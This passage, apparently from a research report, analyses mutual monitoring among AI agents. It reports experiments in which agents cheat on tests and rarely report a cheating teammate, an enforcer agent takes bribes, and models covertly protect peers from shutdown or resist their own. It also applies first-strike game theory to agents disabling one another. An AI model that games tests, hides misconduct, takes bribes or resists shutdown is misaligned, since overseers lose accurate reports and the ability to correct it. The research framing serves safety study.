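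Some of the remedies for collusion work against mutual monitoring. Cartels need to see what their members are doing, so regulators often hide this information from them, for example through sealed bids. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI agents, such as hiding their identities from one another, delaying what they learn about others' actions and restricting their messages. But agents can't catch defections they can't see, and the survey notes that limits on communication could also make it harder to report a plot. Sending the full records to a separate overseer, and only summaries to the other agents, would avoid some of this conflict, but the group would then depend heavily on the overseer.

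Rotating monitors has fewer drawbacks. Public agencies rotate inspectors so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect, and an operator could reassign AI monitors at random. A and B then have less time to build a partnership, and A can't predict which monitor it will have to win over next. Mixing models from different developers should help similarly. Idowu and colleagues cite research in which more varied groups of language models colluded less on prices, and variety also reduces shared blind spots.

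Idowu and colleagues did not themselves test most of these remedies. They describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high together. A large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated the collusion, but the algorithms learned restraint by colluding and being penalized many times.

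## How AI agents treat misconduct by other agents in experiments

A monitor with good reasons to report another agent may still keep quiet, because language models don't always follow their incentives. In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave models the chance to report, fine or protect another agent.

### Reporting a teammate that cheats

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) formed 420 teams of three agents and gave each agent a programming task with tests that it could pass only by cheating. One task, for example, asked for a function that recognizes leap years, but one of its five tests wrongly expected 1900 to be a leap year. To pass all five, an agent had to edit the tests or write in the wrong answer for 1900. To add pressure, the instructions mentioned three failed attempts that the team lead had criticized.

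The researchers scripted a fourth member of each team. In a third of the teams, it announced in the team chat that it had cheated and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." In another third, it wrote that it had left the faulty test failing and had explained this in its report. In the rest, it stayed silent. The researchers also told half of the teams in their instructions that a human auditor would review the chat.

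The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

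The effect was large on DeepSeek's model, but there was almost no effect on several others, a difference that the overall rates don't show. This difference is partly due to timing. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had already written in the expected answer when it first ran the tests, before the fourth member posted anything.

Some agents also adopted the cheating teammate's excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal after reading the teammate's message, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate. Some described cheating as the team's norm, although only one member had said so. If a breach goes unanswered, monitors might similarly conclude that the rule no longer applies.

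Each agent ended its task with a report to the user, where it could mention the teammate's cheating. Agents did so in 31.0% of cases with an announced auditor and 29.0% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences between models were far larger. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the teammate in 96.7% of cases with an auditor and 90.0% without one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 86.7% either way. The rates for the other models ranged from 0% to 20.0%.

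The two Claude models wrote 108 of the 126 reports. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message, so it had nothing to report. The remaining four models wrote 18 reports from 240 agents, or 7.5%.

However, the auditor was a weak test of monitoring. The instructions said that the auditor would review the chat, where the teammate had already confessed, so an agent might have thought a report unnecessary. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the auditor tripling the odds of a report or cutting them by 40%.

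The announcement raised the share of agents that broke the rule against discussing their tasks in the chat from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of their posts pointed out the faulty test, and Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the auditor as someone to report to. Cheating was three to eight percentage points lower in the teams with an auditor, though the researchers had not planned that comparison as a formal test.

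Suppose these reporting rates applied to the five agents, and the other four could stop A only if at least one of them reported it. If each reports independently with a probability of 7.5%, the chance of at least one report is 27%. That is too low to deter A from defecting for even the smallest prize considered earlier, where x* was 50%. Replacing one of the four with an agent that reports as often as Claude Opus 5.5 would raise the chance to about 95%.

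The models that reported cheating never cheated, and the models that cheated rarely reported it. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a group of agents built on a single model will tend either to cheat little or to rarely report cheating. Ozer and colleagues suggest teaming agents that readily report cheating with agents that readily cheat.

Reporting was also easy in this experiment because the scripted teammate couldn't retaliate and the agents had to write a report anyway. Even so, only two agents, both running Claude Opus 5.5, answered the cheating teammate directly and urged it to tell its user.

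### When the enforcer can take payments

Reports deter an agent only if somebody acts on them. *When Transparency Backfires* tested what happens when the agent in charge of punishment can profit from those it judges. It covers 4,320 games, each with five agents and 15 rounds. Every agent received 10 points per round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool gave every agent 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the game.

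At 0.5, an agent that contributes a point gets half of it back, and the group gets 2.5 points in total. Keeping all 10 points therefore leaves an agent 5 points better off than contributing them. The gain is 7 points at 0.3 and 3 points at 0.7.

One agent, the leader, could fine the others. In most of the games, the agents could also offer one another payments with a private note attached, and the leader could accept a payment and still fine the agent that made it. All agents had instructions to maximize their own earnings. Some leaders also had instructions to maximize the group's earnings, and some of those leaders had to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

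The table shows the average fines that leaders running GPT-5.6 Luna imposed on agents that contributed nothing, in games where the record stayed private.

| Leader's instructions | Fine if the agent offered no payment | Fine if it offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Group's earnings as well | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

A fine of 7.7 outweighs even the largest gain from contributing nothing, and a fine of 1.8 doesn't outweigh the smallest. So leaders that looked only after themselves fined heavily enough to deter, except when an agent offered them something. Leaders with a duty to the group fined too little to deter even agents that offered nothing. (These are averages over games with different gains, so leaders may have fined more heavily in some of them.)

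When a member contributed nothing, offered the leader a payment and escaped a fine, it did the same in the next round 75% to 83% of the time. When leaders rejected an offer, the members that had made it raised their contributions by 1.2 to 2.9 points on average.

In groups running Claude Haiku 5.5, members rarely offered payments, and an offer usually brought no leniency. But leaders often fined more than was useful, and each fine removed points from the group. When leaders pursued only their own earnings, allowing payments cut the group's earnings by 11.5%, because fines rose and contributions fell.

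The experimenters also tested whether it would help to publish the record, so that every agent saw past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's decisions on those offers and all fines. When all five agents made their own choices, publishing the record lowered earnings by 7.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna leaders that cared only about their own earnings. It raised earnings by 9.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders that put the group first, and made no clear difference in the other four cases.

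The experimenters then replaced one member with a scripted agent that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. The table shows the whole group's earnings per round in these games. A group in which nobody contributed or paid fines would earn 50 points per round, and one in which everyone contributed everything would average 125.

| Model | Leader's instructions | Record private | Record published | Change |
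|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own earnings only | 72.2 | 61.2 | −15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Group's earnings as well | 66.7 | 58.5 | −12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Group's earnings first | 74.7 | 72.1 | −3.5% (could be chance) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own earnings only | 60.7 | 58.0 | −4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group's earnings as well | 60.2 | 56.5 | −6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group's earnings first | 61.5 | 56.2 | −8.6% |

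Publication did not help in any of the six cases. GPT-5.6 Luna members could now see that agents that paid the leader escaped fines, and their own offers to the leader rose sharply. Claude Haiku 5.5 members made few offers, but some groups contributed less once they could see that one agent gave nothing, even when the leader fined it.

Would-be defectors can learn from a published record how likely punishment is, so the record deters them only if that likelihood is high. The members also couldn't replace or fine a lenient leader, so about all they could do in response to what they learned was contribute less. The experimenters published everything at once, so the results don't show whether revealing the free rider or revealing the leader's leniency did more harm.

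A bribe of 1 point out of 10 was enough to win leniency here, and agent A could offer much more, since disabling the other four agents was worth 120 units to it in the earlier example. But A would have to give a monitor the bribe in advance, because the monitor could not collect it after being disabled.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

A monitor may favor the agent it is watching even if nobody has bribed it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave eight models routine tasks at a fictional company. If a model followed its instructions, the company would shut down another model. The researchers did not tell the model to protect the other one, and the two were linked only by a record of their past work together.

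All eight models tested sometimes acted against their instructions to keep a peer model running. How often they did this varied widely, reaching 99% in some conditions. They protected peers with a record of cooperation more often, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Some models followed their instructions when they expected humans to be watching and protected the peer when they didn't.

Secondary reports disagree about where the study appeared. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* places it in the journal *Science* on April 2, 2026. A day later, Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) called it a working paper, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists it in its 2026 program.

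The researchers don't know why the models protect other models. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, lists possible explanations, including role-playing, imitation of training data and an overly broad aversion to harm. Kahn also reports that Google DeepMind traced earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, who led the study of peer protection, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the institute behind the study, uses the term "peer-preservation" to describe the behavior without making any claim about intent. It warns that monitors with this tendency could become reluctant to flag failures or recommend a shutdown.

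An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the eight models, with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original rates, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup, their results also differed from those they had published. A measured rate may therefore not hold for a model of the same name a few months later.

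The replication also replaced the peer AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This result fits a general reluctance to cause someone serious harm better than it fits a special loyalty among AIs.

If monitors are reluctant in this way, a harsher penalty could weaken deterrence. In the earlier example with an x* of 50%, A still got 1 unit a day after a failed attack. If failure meant shutdown and 0 units, x* would fall to 40%. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors stop 60% of attempts when the penalty is a smaller share, but only 30% when it is shutdown. Then only the milder penalty would deter A, because 60% is above its x* of 50%, while 30% is below the x* of 40% for shutdown.

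The experiments don't show that monitors would go this far to protect an attacker. The other model had typically done poor work, or its files were on a server the company was about to retire, but it had not attacked anyone. A model might be much less protective of an agent that was trying to disable it.

Kahn reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse such tasks openly, saying that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous than secretly protecting the other model, because the operator can give the task to another monitor. An operator who receives a false report that all is well doesn't know that anything needs doing.

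*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang, ICML 2026) tested how the presence of a peer affects a model's response to its own shutdown. GPT-4o resisted in 1% of cases without a peer in the scenario and 43% with one, while Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 83%. Putting agents together so that they can watch one another might therefore make them harder to shut down, and interdiction depends on being able to do so. However, behavior differed across the four models tested, and Yang found three patterns: overriding the shutdown, refusing on principle and complying fully.

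### Which arrangements get models to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. Six models played four games with a temptation to cheat, including the prisoner's dilemma, and each model was told to maximize its own points. Without any of these methods in place, the newer models defected almost every time.

The table shows the share of the possible benefit of cooperation that players achieved under each arrangement, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

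| Arrangement | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own record | 32% | |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 23% | |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In mediation, agents can let a third party move for them, following a plan they all know beforehand, which depends on who else has joined. Under a contract, they agree in advance to payments that depend on what each of them does. The agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves. In theory, every arrangement in the table can sustain full cooperation, so the size of the gaps surprised the researchers. The averages vary a good deal between games, so the order of the top three is less certain than the finding that reputation works poorly.

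Reputation led to punishment, with the models defecting at least 80% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good record brought little reward. The fuller records slightly reduced cooperation, although in theory they should help an agent tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection.

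In the repetition condition, varying the chance of another round between 70% and 90% had little effect on cooperation. In the reputation condition, a lower chance went with more cooperation, the opposite of what theory predicts. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* found that cooperation responded more clearly to the discount factor, but it tested a much wider range of values. Predicting what a current model will do from precise calculations of how much it values future payoffs would be risky.

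Repetition and reputation depend on later rounds, which an unrecoverable defection takes away. Mediation and contracts take effect before or during the choice, though a contract still needs someone who can collect the payment afterwards. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports a similar result from a marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a court with access to a public ledger.

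The simulated population reached near-perfect cooperation by gradually dropping the models that earned less. This is less reassuring for a group that a single defection can destroy, because such a group may not survive 1,000 steps of selection.

### From small breaches to unrecoverable ones

These experiments support two modest conclusions about mutual monitoring. First, whether agents report misconduct depends more on the choice of model than on an announcement that someone is watching, at least for the kind of announcement that Ozer and colleagues tested. Second, letting agents see misconduct does not by itself make them act against it. Most agents that read a teammate's confession never reported it, publishing the leader's record did not stop the bribes, and fuller reputations did not increase cooperation.

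None of these experiments let an agent commit a real unrecoverable defection. The agents could cheat on a programming test or keep points for themselves, and the group carried on afterwards. The shutdown scenarios had the highest stakes, but in them the monitor was trying to prevent a permanent loss, and the company was fictional. Higher stakes could make models more willing to report, because the harm is obvious, or less willing, because the accused has more to lose.

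The scripted settings are another weakness. Ozer and colleagues used one fixed message about one kind of rule, and the free rider in *When Transparency Backfires* never changed its offer after a fine. Real agents would adapt to their monitors and could have long histories with them. Models may also recognize that a scenario is artificial and behave differently.

There is some evidence that models also protect their peers in more realistic settings. Kahn reports that Song's team saw this when models ran inside software that companies use to build agents, though the scenario was still invented. *Peer preservation in LLMs* points to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took unauthorized actions to help one another. Nobody had scripted that, but a single incident is weak evidence of how often agents would do it.

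The samples are also too small to show that monitors reach the very high success rates that may be needed when a defection is unrecoverable. Ozer and colleagues tested 30 agents of each model in each condition with a cheating teammate. A model that reports 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of reporting in all 30 cases, so a perfect score would not reliably distinguish it from one that reports 99.9% of the time. To be 95% confident that a monitor fails less than once in a thousand cases, researchers would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

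The main experiment by Ozer and colleagues cost $51 in model fees, or about four cents per agent. At that average price, running 3,000 cases would cost around $120. It is much harder to build a scenario that predicts how a monitor would respond to a real attack.

Researchers could at least add an irreversible move to a repeated game. One agent could have the option of permanently removing the others and taking their earnings, while the experimenters varied the prize and the probability that the attack is stopped. This would show whether models hold back when that probability reaches x*, and whether the other agents keep watching when nobody has attacked for a long time. The experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, in which people chose between settling and fighting, could serve as a model.

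## How monitoring can prevent or provoke a first strike

In the examples so far, A attacks and the other agents watch. But each of the others could also disable the rest, and A knows it. An agent that prefers peace may still attack if it expects to be attacked, so what it learns from monitoring can make it either less or more likely to strike first.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling described the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may fire because he suspects that the other is about to shoot or is frightened enough to shoot first.

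In this game, A does best by keeping the peace if B does and by attacking if B attacks, whereas in the skimming game defecting was the better choice whatever the partner did. The table shows illustrative payoffs for A, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 100 | 0 |
| A attacks | 80 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that A assigns to an attack by B. Keeping the peace is worth 100(1 − p) to A, and attacking is worth 80(1 − p) + 20p. Attacking is better when 20p is more than 20(1 − p), so A attacks once it thinks an attack by B is more than 50% likely. In general, A attacks when

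p/(1 − p) > (peace − striking first)/(mutual attack − being struck).

The numerator is what A loses by attacking an agent that would have kept the peace, and the denominator is what A loses by waiting when the other agent attacks. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) uses the term "critical risk" for the value of p at which attacking and waiting are equally good.

Now suppose that striking first is worth 97. A still prefers peace, but it loses only 3 units if it attacks a peaceful B, and it still loses 20 if it waits and B is hostile. The fraction is 3/20, and the threshold falls to about 13%. If striking first were worth 120, A would attack even if it were certain that B was peaceful. Fear of B would then not affect A's choice, and the others could deter A only if they were likely enough to stop the attack.

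In a model by Schelling, mutual suspicion either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain, so a small risk doesn't always grow into war as each side fears the other's fear. Each player has a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or error, and both players know these chances. Suppose A will attack if the chance of B attacking is above 13%. If B has a 12% chance of attacking by mistake, A doesn't attack. B can work this out, so B has nothing extra to fear, and the risk stays at 12%. If B's chance is 14%, A attacks, B foresees it, and both attack for certain, even if A never makes mistakes.

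That result depends on calm calculation. Schelling got a different result when he assumed that the man and the burglar shoot out of nervousness, and that each becomes more nervous as the other does. Suppose each agent's chance of attacking is 2% plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at 4%. If each agent adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 20%. If each adds the other's full chance, they keep rising until one of the agents attacks. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces Schelling's idea of stability to the models of national income he built as a young economist, in which a shock can also die out or grow.

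AI agents might behave more like the nervous burglar than the calm one. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a worrying message could make an attack somewhat more likely without making it certain.

An agent in a larger group has more possible attackers to fear. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, studied the incentives of several nuclear powers in every coalition they could form. If A thinks each of the other four agents has an independent 4% chance of attacking, it should put the chance that at least one attacks at about 15%. That exceeds the 13% threshold, even though the chance for each agent alone is well below it.

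The same fear could arise between people and AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a situation in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects them to shut it down. Both might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

### How survival and warning reduce the fear

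Second-strike capability removes the incentive to strike first if both sides have it. Suppose B keeps a copy of itself where A can't reach it, and the copy would disable A after an attack. Striking first is then worth only 20 to A, the same as a mutual attack, and A's threshold for striking first rises from 50% to 80%. If A has a protected copy too, waiting to be struck is also worth 20, so A gains nothing by going first, even if it is sure that B will attack.

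Weapons that can't survive an attack have the opposite effect. Ellsberg considered a proposal to station American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one. But they would do great damage if the United States fired first. The Soviet Union would therefore have more to lose by waiting, so it would need less evidence of an American attack before deciding to strike.

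Early warning can partly make up for an agent's inability to survive a surprise attack. Suppose a successful attack is worth 120 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, but a victim that notices in time can fight back, which gives both sides 20. The next table shows how A's threshold changes if both agents get better at noticing attacks.

| Chance that a surprise attack succeeds | Value of striking first | Value of waiting if the other attacks | Belief at which A attacks |
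|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 0 | Attacks whatever it believes |
| 75% | 95 | 5 | 25% |
| 50% | 70 | 10 | 75% |
| 25% | 45 | 15 | 92% |
| 0% | 20 | 20 | Never attacks |

Monitoring makes A's own attack less promising and makes waiting less dangerous. A therefore has a reason to want B to monitor it well, because B is less likely to attack if it doesn't fear a surprise attack. Schelling compared this to two business partners who don't fully trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. In an essay republished as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), he argued that military cooperation with a potential enemy can likewise improve a country's own position.

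### False alarms

A warning system good enough to catch real attacks will sometimes report attacks that aren't happening. Suppose A thinks there is a 1% chance that B will attack on a given day. A's alarm sounds on 95% of days with an attack and 5% of days without one. Over 10,000 days, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 attacks. It also sounds on 495 of the 9,900 peaceful days. Of the 590 alarms, 95 are real, so when the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is about 16%.

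A waits if its threshold is 50% but strikes if its threshold is 13%, and that strike is wrong five times out of six. Without the alarm, A would have put the chance at 1% and waited at either threshold, so monitoring provokes the strike when the threshold is 13%.

If striking first is worth 97, acting on every alarm raises A's average payoff only from 99 to about 99.04. B loses almost 5 units on average, because A wrongly destroys it on nearly 5% of days. Acting on the alarm is still the better choice for A, so pointing out the harm to B won't stop a purely selfish agent.

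The danger grows once B understands A's policy. Suppose B means no harm and has the same kind of alarm. B can work out that A's false alarms raise the chance of an attack by A from 1% to about 6%. If B's alarm then goes off, the chance of an attack is 55%, which is enough to make B strike even if its threshold is 50%. Each agent now has better reason to believe its alarms, even though neither has become more hostile.

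A more accurate alarm can make A more likely to strike by mistake. If A's alarm gave false warnings on 7% of peaceful days instead of 5%, an alarm would mean only a 12% chance of attack, and A would ignore it. Cutting the rate from 7% to 5% therefore starts the mistaken strikes. Cutting it further, to 0.1%, reduces them to about one day in a thousand. A group that improves its monitoring gradually could therefore make mistaken strikes more likely before making them rare.

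Wilson recounts that by October 1957 the United States' bomber command was placing up to a third of its force on 15-minute alert so that the planes could escape a surprise attack. Soviet officials cited a press report that meteorites and birds on radar screens had already caused American bombers to take off. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that if the Soviet Union launched its own bombers at such a moment, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that war had begun.

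The United States dealt with false alarms by making its response to an alarm reversible. Bombers flew to a set point and went no further without a special order. Albert Wohlstetter, who had recommended the procedure, reasoned that a force which ignored false alarms might also ignore a real one.

The five agents could do something similar. Suppose A can respond to an alarm by isolating itself from the network, which lowers its payoff by 1 unit but lets it fight back if the attack is real. If the alarm is false, isolation is then worth 99 and striking is worth 97. If the alarm is real, both are worth 20. A therefore has no reason to strike, however likely it thinks an attack is. But the other agents would have to be able to tell isolation from preparation for an attack. When the American commander explained the bomber procedure in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw at once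 that the Soviet Union might mistake the flights for a real attack.

### The Kent–Thaler index

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler developed an index in 1989 to compare how strongly different nuclear forces tempt each side to strike first. Kent describes it in a 2008 memoir published by RAND, the research institute where they worked. The cost of a war to one side is

damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted),

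where both kinds of damage are fractions of what each side values. The 0.3 reflects an assumption that each side cares more about protecting itself than about hurting the enemy.

Suppose the side that strikes first suffers 75% damage and inflicts 90%. Its cost is 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.78. The side that strikes second suffers 90% and inflicts 75%, so its cost is 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.975. Dividing the first cost by the second gives a ratio of 0.8. The index multiplies the two sides' ratios, so it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if both have the same forces.

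An index of 1 means neither side reduces its cost by going first. An index of 0 means at least one side could strike first at no cost. Kent and Thaler used the index to compare sets of forces, not to judge how safe any of them was, so an index of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance of peace.

Each ratio is roughly the probability of attack above which a side would strike first. If peace brings no loss and striking first brings a loss of 0.78 whatever the other side does, a side that expects an attack with probability p has an expected loss of p × 0.975 from waiting. It strikes if p exceeds 0.78/0.975, or 0.8. The product of the two ratios can hide a dangerous imbalance. Ratios of 0.64 and 1 also multiply to 0.64, but one side would then strike when it thought an attack more than 64% likely, rather than 80%. If Schelling is right that one side's decision to attack leads both to attack, the lower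 ratio matters most.

Putting more submarines to sea and more bombers on alert in a crisis improved the index, because forces that can survive an attack give the enemy less reason to strike first. Kent treated mistakes and misread intentions as a separate problem, so the index doesn't count the false alarms that a higher state of alert might cause. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that simply reducing the number of weapons did little for stability and could harm it. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defenses generally reduced stability.

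Missile reductions can be harmful. Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile on the ground. If both sides have 20, the victim of a first strike can expect to have 10 left. If both have 10, it can expect to have only 5, which may be too few to deter. Schelling similarly argued that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missiles.

Military forces may not be the main cause of a first strike. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that analysts gave them too much weight. Davis imagined how leaders might come to order a first strike and checked these scenarios against research on human error. Most involved desperation and fatalism, such as a conviction that the enemy was almost certain to attack. In the notation used here, a leader in a crisis may come to believe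 that p is close to 1 whatever the evidence. Tan's model of the race to artificial general intelligence makes a similar assumption, that a rival will go ahead anyway.

### When a first-strike advantage does not lead to war

*Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) argues that an advantage to striking first does not necessarily make a crisis dangerous. It identifies four general conditions that keep games completely stable even though each side would do better to strike first than second.

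Agents have other options besides waiting and attacking, and an important one is backing down. Suppose A can end a crisis by giving B some of its processor time, which leaves A with 60. If striking first is worth 80, A waits when it thinks an attack is less than 40% likely and concedes when it thinks one is more likely than that. Attacking is never its best choice. If striking first is worth 97, a concession would have to leave A with at least 87 for attacking never to be A's best choice. A also has no reason to concede if it expects B to take the processor time and attack anyway.

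*Crisis stability games* (1993) is less reassuring. It added detail to an existing model of escalation and found that the solution could switch from restraint to a first strike, depending on the game's structure and payoffs. This is a reason to distrust any general claim about whether agents with a first-strike advantage will attack.

The effect of adding weapons also depends on what the players know. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2010) compares a setting in which both sides have the same information with one in which their information differs, so that neither can be sure what the other will do. In the paper's model, more weapons always make peace easier to sustain when both sides have the same information. When their information differs, more weapons still discourage attacks made for gain, but they can also make it more dangerous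 to be caught unprepared, so over some range they can make peace harder to sustain.

The formula for the threshold shows how both can happen. The payoffs in the table below are invented, and peace is still worth 100.

| Weapons on each side | Striking first | Mutual attack | Being struck | Belief at which A attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 90 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| More | 85 | 15 | −45 | 20% |
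| Many | 30 | −50 | −60 | 88% |

Going from few weapons to a moderate number lowers the value of striking first by only 5 but makes being struck much worse, so A becomes more willing to attack first. With many weapons, war is terrible for A however it starts, so A needs to be nearly certain of an attack before it strikes. Giving agents a modest ability to hurt one another could therefore be more dangerous than giving them almost none.

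### Reassurance, exposure and attribution

Monitoring can lower p by showing that nobody is preparing an attack. In a passage quoted in the online review *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, Schelling recounts a suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution, because they might be the only people who could persuade the enemy that no attack was coming.

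But an inspector who can confirm that B has no attack ready may also learn where B keeps its backup copy. If that raises the value of striking first from 80 to 97, A's threshold falls from 50% to 13%. Monitoring still helps if it reassures A enough to keep p below 13%. If the value rises above 100, reassurance no longer helps, because A prefers attacking to peace.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control between states. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They find evidence of the problem in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, in the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

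Kent's RAND memoir describes calculations showing that some kinds of cheating on arms agreements could make a first strike less likely. If each side knew that the other had hidden weapons but not where they were, neither could hope to destroy them all. The researchers found this so shocking that they decided not to emphasize it. For the five agents, the result suggests letting monitors see anything that could be used for an attack but hiding some other things, such as the location of backups. That distinction is hard to make if a backup could itself attack.

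Monitors may also see an attack but not know who is behind it. Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky study this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, a defender sees an uncertain signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the culprit. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too.

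Suppose somebody damages B's part of the system, and B initially thinks A, C, D and E are equally likely culprits, at 25% each. If E becomes three times as likely to attack as each of the others, B's suspicion of E rises to 50% and its suspicion of A falls to about 17%. If B retaliates only against agents it suspects by at least 20%, A can now attack B without triggering retaliation.

Better detection therefore doesn't always strengthen deterrence. Baliga and his co-authors find that reducing false alarms strengthens it, but that detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken it. Hugging Face didn't know at first who had attacked it in July 2026. If its only response had been to permanently disable the most likely culprit, it could have destroyed an innocent party. An agent that wanted B and C to fight could also exploit such a policy by attacking B and making the attack look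 like C's.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal to apply this reasoning to AI concerns states that monitor one another's AI projects, not AI agents that monitor each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

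They reason that a state racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, endangers everyone if it loses control of its AI and can dominate its rivals if it keeps control. Its rivals will therefore act before the project succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

The rivals could escalate in stages, starting with espionage, such as breaking into developers' phones and messages. They would then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to damage the training data or the model. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI.

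In this report's terms, MAIM is mostly deterrence by interdiction. Rivals could not punish a state that had won lasting dominance, so they must stop it before it gets that far. Hendrycks and colleagues think stopping it is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, with no treaty needed.

Much depends on early detection. Suppose a bid for dominance takes 12 months from its first visible step to the point where sabotage would come too late, and rivals need 6 months on average to recognize it and 3 months to prepare their response. By the formula for interdiction in time, they have about a 78% chance of stopping the bid. If AI speeds up the work and the bid takes only 4 months, the chance falls to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sudden acceleration in AI research would be hard for MAIM to handle.

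Rivals can see a large data center by satellite, but they can't see what it is training. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A state could therefore miss a real bid, or mistake an ordinary commercial service for one. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so they don't have to rely on spying alone. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a project's code on site and report only whether it complies. That would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the inspected state could prove that it complies without revealing its secrets.

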